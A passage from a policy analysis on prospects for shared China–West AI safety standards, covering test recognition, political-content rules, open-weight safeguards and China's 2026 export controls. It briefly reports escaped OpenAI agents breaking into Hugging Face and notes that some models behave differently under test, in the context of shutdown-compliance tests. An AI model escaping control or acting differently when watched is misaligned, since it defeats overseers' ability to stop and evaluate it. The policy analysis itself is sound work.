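Governments can also keep their own rules and accept each other's test results. A laboratory in Shanghai might use a method both sides have approved to test whether an agent stops when told to, and a European regulator would accept its report instead of ordering another test. Each government would still decide what result counts as a pass. At the first meeting of TC260's AI working group, Zhou Bowen suggested exploring this kind of mutual recognition.

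Electrical products are already certified in much this way. Under an IEC scheme, certification bodies in China and the United States accept many of each other's test reports and check mainly for national differences. Computer security is less encouraging, because China turned the international criteria for evaluating secure IT products into a national standard but has not joined the arrangement under which about thirty countries recognise each other's certificates. Countries evidently need more trust to accept a foreign laboratory's results than to adopt an international standard.

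China and the West will probably have separate standards texts, whether or not their tests converge, because Chinese safety rules include political censorship and many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

#### Political content

The first of the five risk categories in TC260's requirements for generative AI is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it should not answer. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI diverge fundamentally, and these tests are a good example. No Western standards body could adopt these tests, and an American one would probably treat a high score as a defect. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models, it recorded how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives and counted this against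 them.

China's content rules need not prevent agreement on frontier risk. A test of whether a model helps someone develop a dangerous pathogen, for example, does not depend on views of the Communist Party. China also often adopts international standards with national modifications, so it could accept a common text on frontier risk and keep its content rules in a separate document.

Foreign recognition of Chinese test results would work only if laboratories reported each risk separately and named the model, which CAICT has often not done. If a laboratory issued one overall pass for all kinds of *anquan*, a foreign regulator could not tell whether the model was good at refusing questions about weapons or only questions about Tiananmen.

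#### Open weights

Western safeguards rely heavily on the developer's control of its own service, which doesn't help once people have downloaded a model's weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

A standard that required developers to monitor users or block misuse after release would effectively ban open-weight models above a certain level of danger. China and some Western developers would almost certainly oppose it. Leaving the requirement out, however, would omit much of what makes the Western frameworks effective.

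Chinese companies have begun to address part of the problem by acting before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do real harm.

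A common standard could build on this by setting requirements for the model itself instead of the service around it. The European code already does this in part, since it calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to retrain a model and takes account of how the developer releases it. For an open-weight model, testers would try to restore a removed ability through training and measure how much of it they recovered. Someone with enough skill and computing power may always be able to restore the ability, in which case the standard would have to specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand.

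A strict standard would also hinder defenders. After escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

### China's export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports. One proposed ban covers AI that generates and mutates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government systems. Companies would need a licence to export other technologies, including AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

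The proposal also covers the weights, source code and training methods of large models. ChinaTalk describes three thresholds, any one of which would be enough to require a licence:

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training | None, by Epoch's estimates |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
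| Among the world's ten best on a measure such as performance, usage or safety | Depends on the ranking |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that the controls would apply to models trained on "important data", a broad legal category of information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public. If that condition applies to all three thresholds, fewer models may need a licence than the table suggests.

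The first figure also appears in California's SB 53 and Biden's 2023 order on AI, and China's commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. Chinese officials are evidently willing to borrow an American figure. But they have used it to decide who may receive a model, and none of the three thresholds requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model inside China.

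The ranking threshold could slightly discourage safety work. Because safety is one of the measures, a developer that published excellent safety results might bring its model under the controls. ChinaTalk points out that companies would also have an incentive to rush out a model's weights before the rules became final, because the controls would not cover technology that is already public.

The ministry gives safety as its main reason for the export controls. Its spokesperson told Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), that they would keep dangerous tools from malicious groups and ensure that AI remained under human control. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on large models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, while those on cyber tools are meant for security. This seems right, because a company can serve the same powerful model to foreigners without a licence through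 an API, which does not give them the weights. A rule designed mainly to stop misuse would focus more on what those users could do with the model.

The rules will probably affect open-weight releases less than the thresholds suggest. Open-sourcing would qualify for an automatic licence, and AI Safety in China concluded in October that the rules were "not the end of open weight".

Participation in international standard-setting would also qualify for an automatic licence, so Chinese experts should not have to wait for permission to take part in an ISO or ITU project. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) cites both provisions as proof that China remains open. Akin cautions that the ministry has not published all the details of these easier procedures.

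The export rules could still hinder shared tests. Foreign testers could use a Chinese model through its API, but they would need its weights for tests that retrain it, which are the tests open-weight models most need before release. Installing a restricted model on a foreign computer counts as an export, so the developer would probably need a licence to send unreleased weights to a British or American laboratory. The simplest solution would be to let a Chinese laboratory run the tests, but foreign governments might not trust the results.

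The consultation ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry.

### The easiest and hardest provisions to share

| Provision | Common ground | Main obstacle | Prospect |
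|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | US–China channel agreed in September | No published definition of "serious" | Easiest |
| Agent identities, permissions and logs | TC260's drafts and existing security standards | Competing technical designs | Good |
| A list of frontier risks | TC260, the European code, DeepSeek's policy | Different priorities | Good |
| Tests of whether an agent stops when told to | Chinese and Western concern about loss of control | Models that behave differently under test | Fair |
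| Tests for cyber and biological capabilities | Bessent's planned exchange on testing | Secrecy and export controls | Fair, but slow |
| Capability thresholds with a stopping rule | The European code and DeepSeek's policy | American opposition to global rules; no official Chinese equivalent | Poor |
| Safeguards after release | Developers' own online services | Open-weight models | Poor |
| Limits on political content | None | Opposite aims | None |

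The provisions near the top, unlike those near the bottom, leave each government free to decide what its companies may release. Separate texts with some shared tests therefore look more likely than a common standard, at least for the next few years. Rivalry over chips would slow agreement on shared tests but need not prevent it, since a shared test of an agent's stop function gives neither side a commercial advantage.

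The model that helps novices towards a biological weapon would be a much harder case. British and Chinese scientists might agree on how to run the uplift trial, but both governments would be reluctant to share the instructions and detailed results, which could help someone plan an attack. They could start by exchanging only the trial's design and a summary of the results. Even if both sides accepted that the model gave significant help, a European regulator could hold the developer to its stopping rule, while in China the outcome would depend on the developer's own policy or on any action the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) chose to take.
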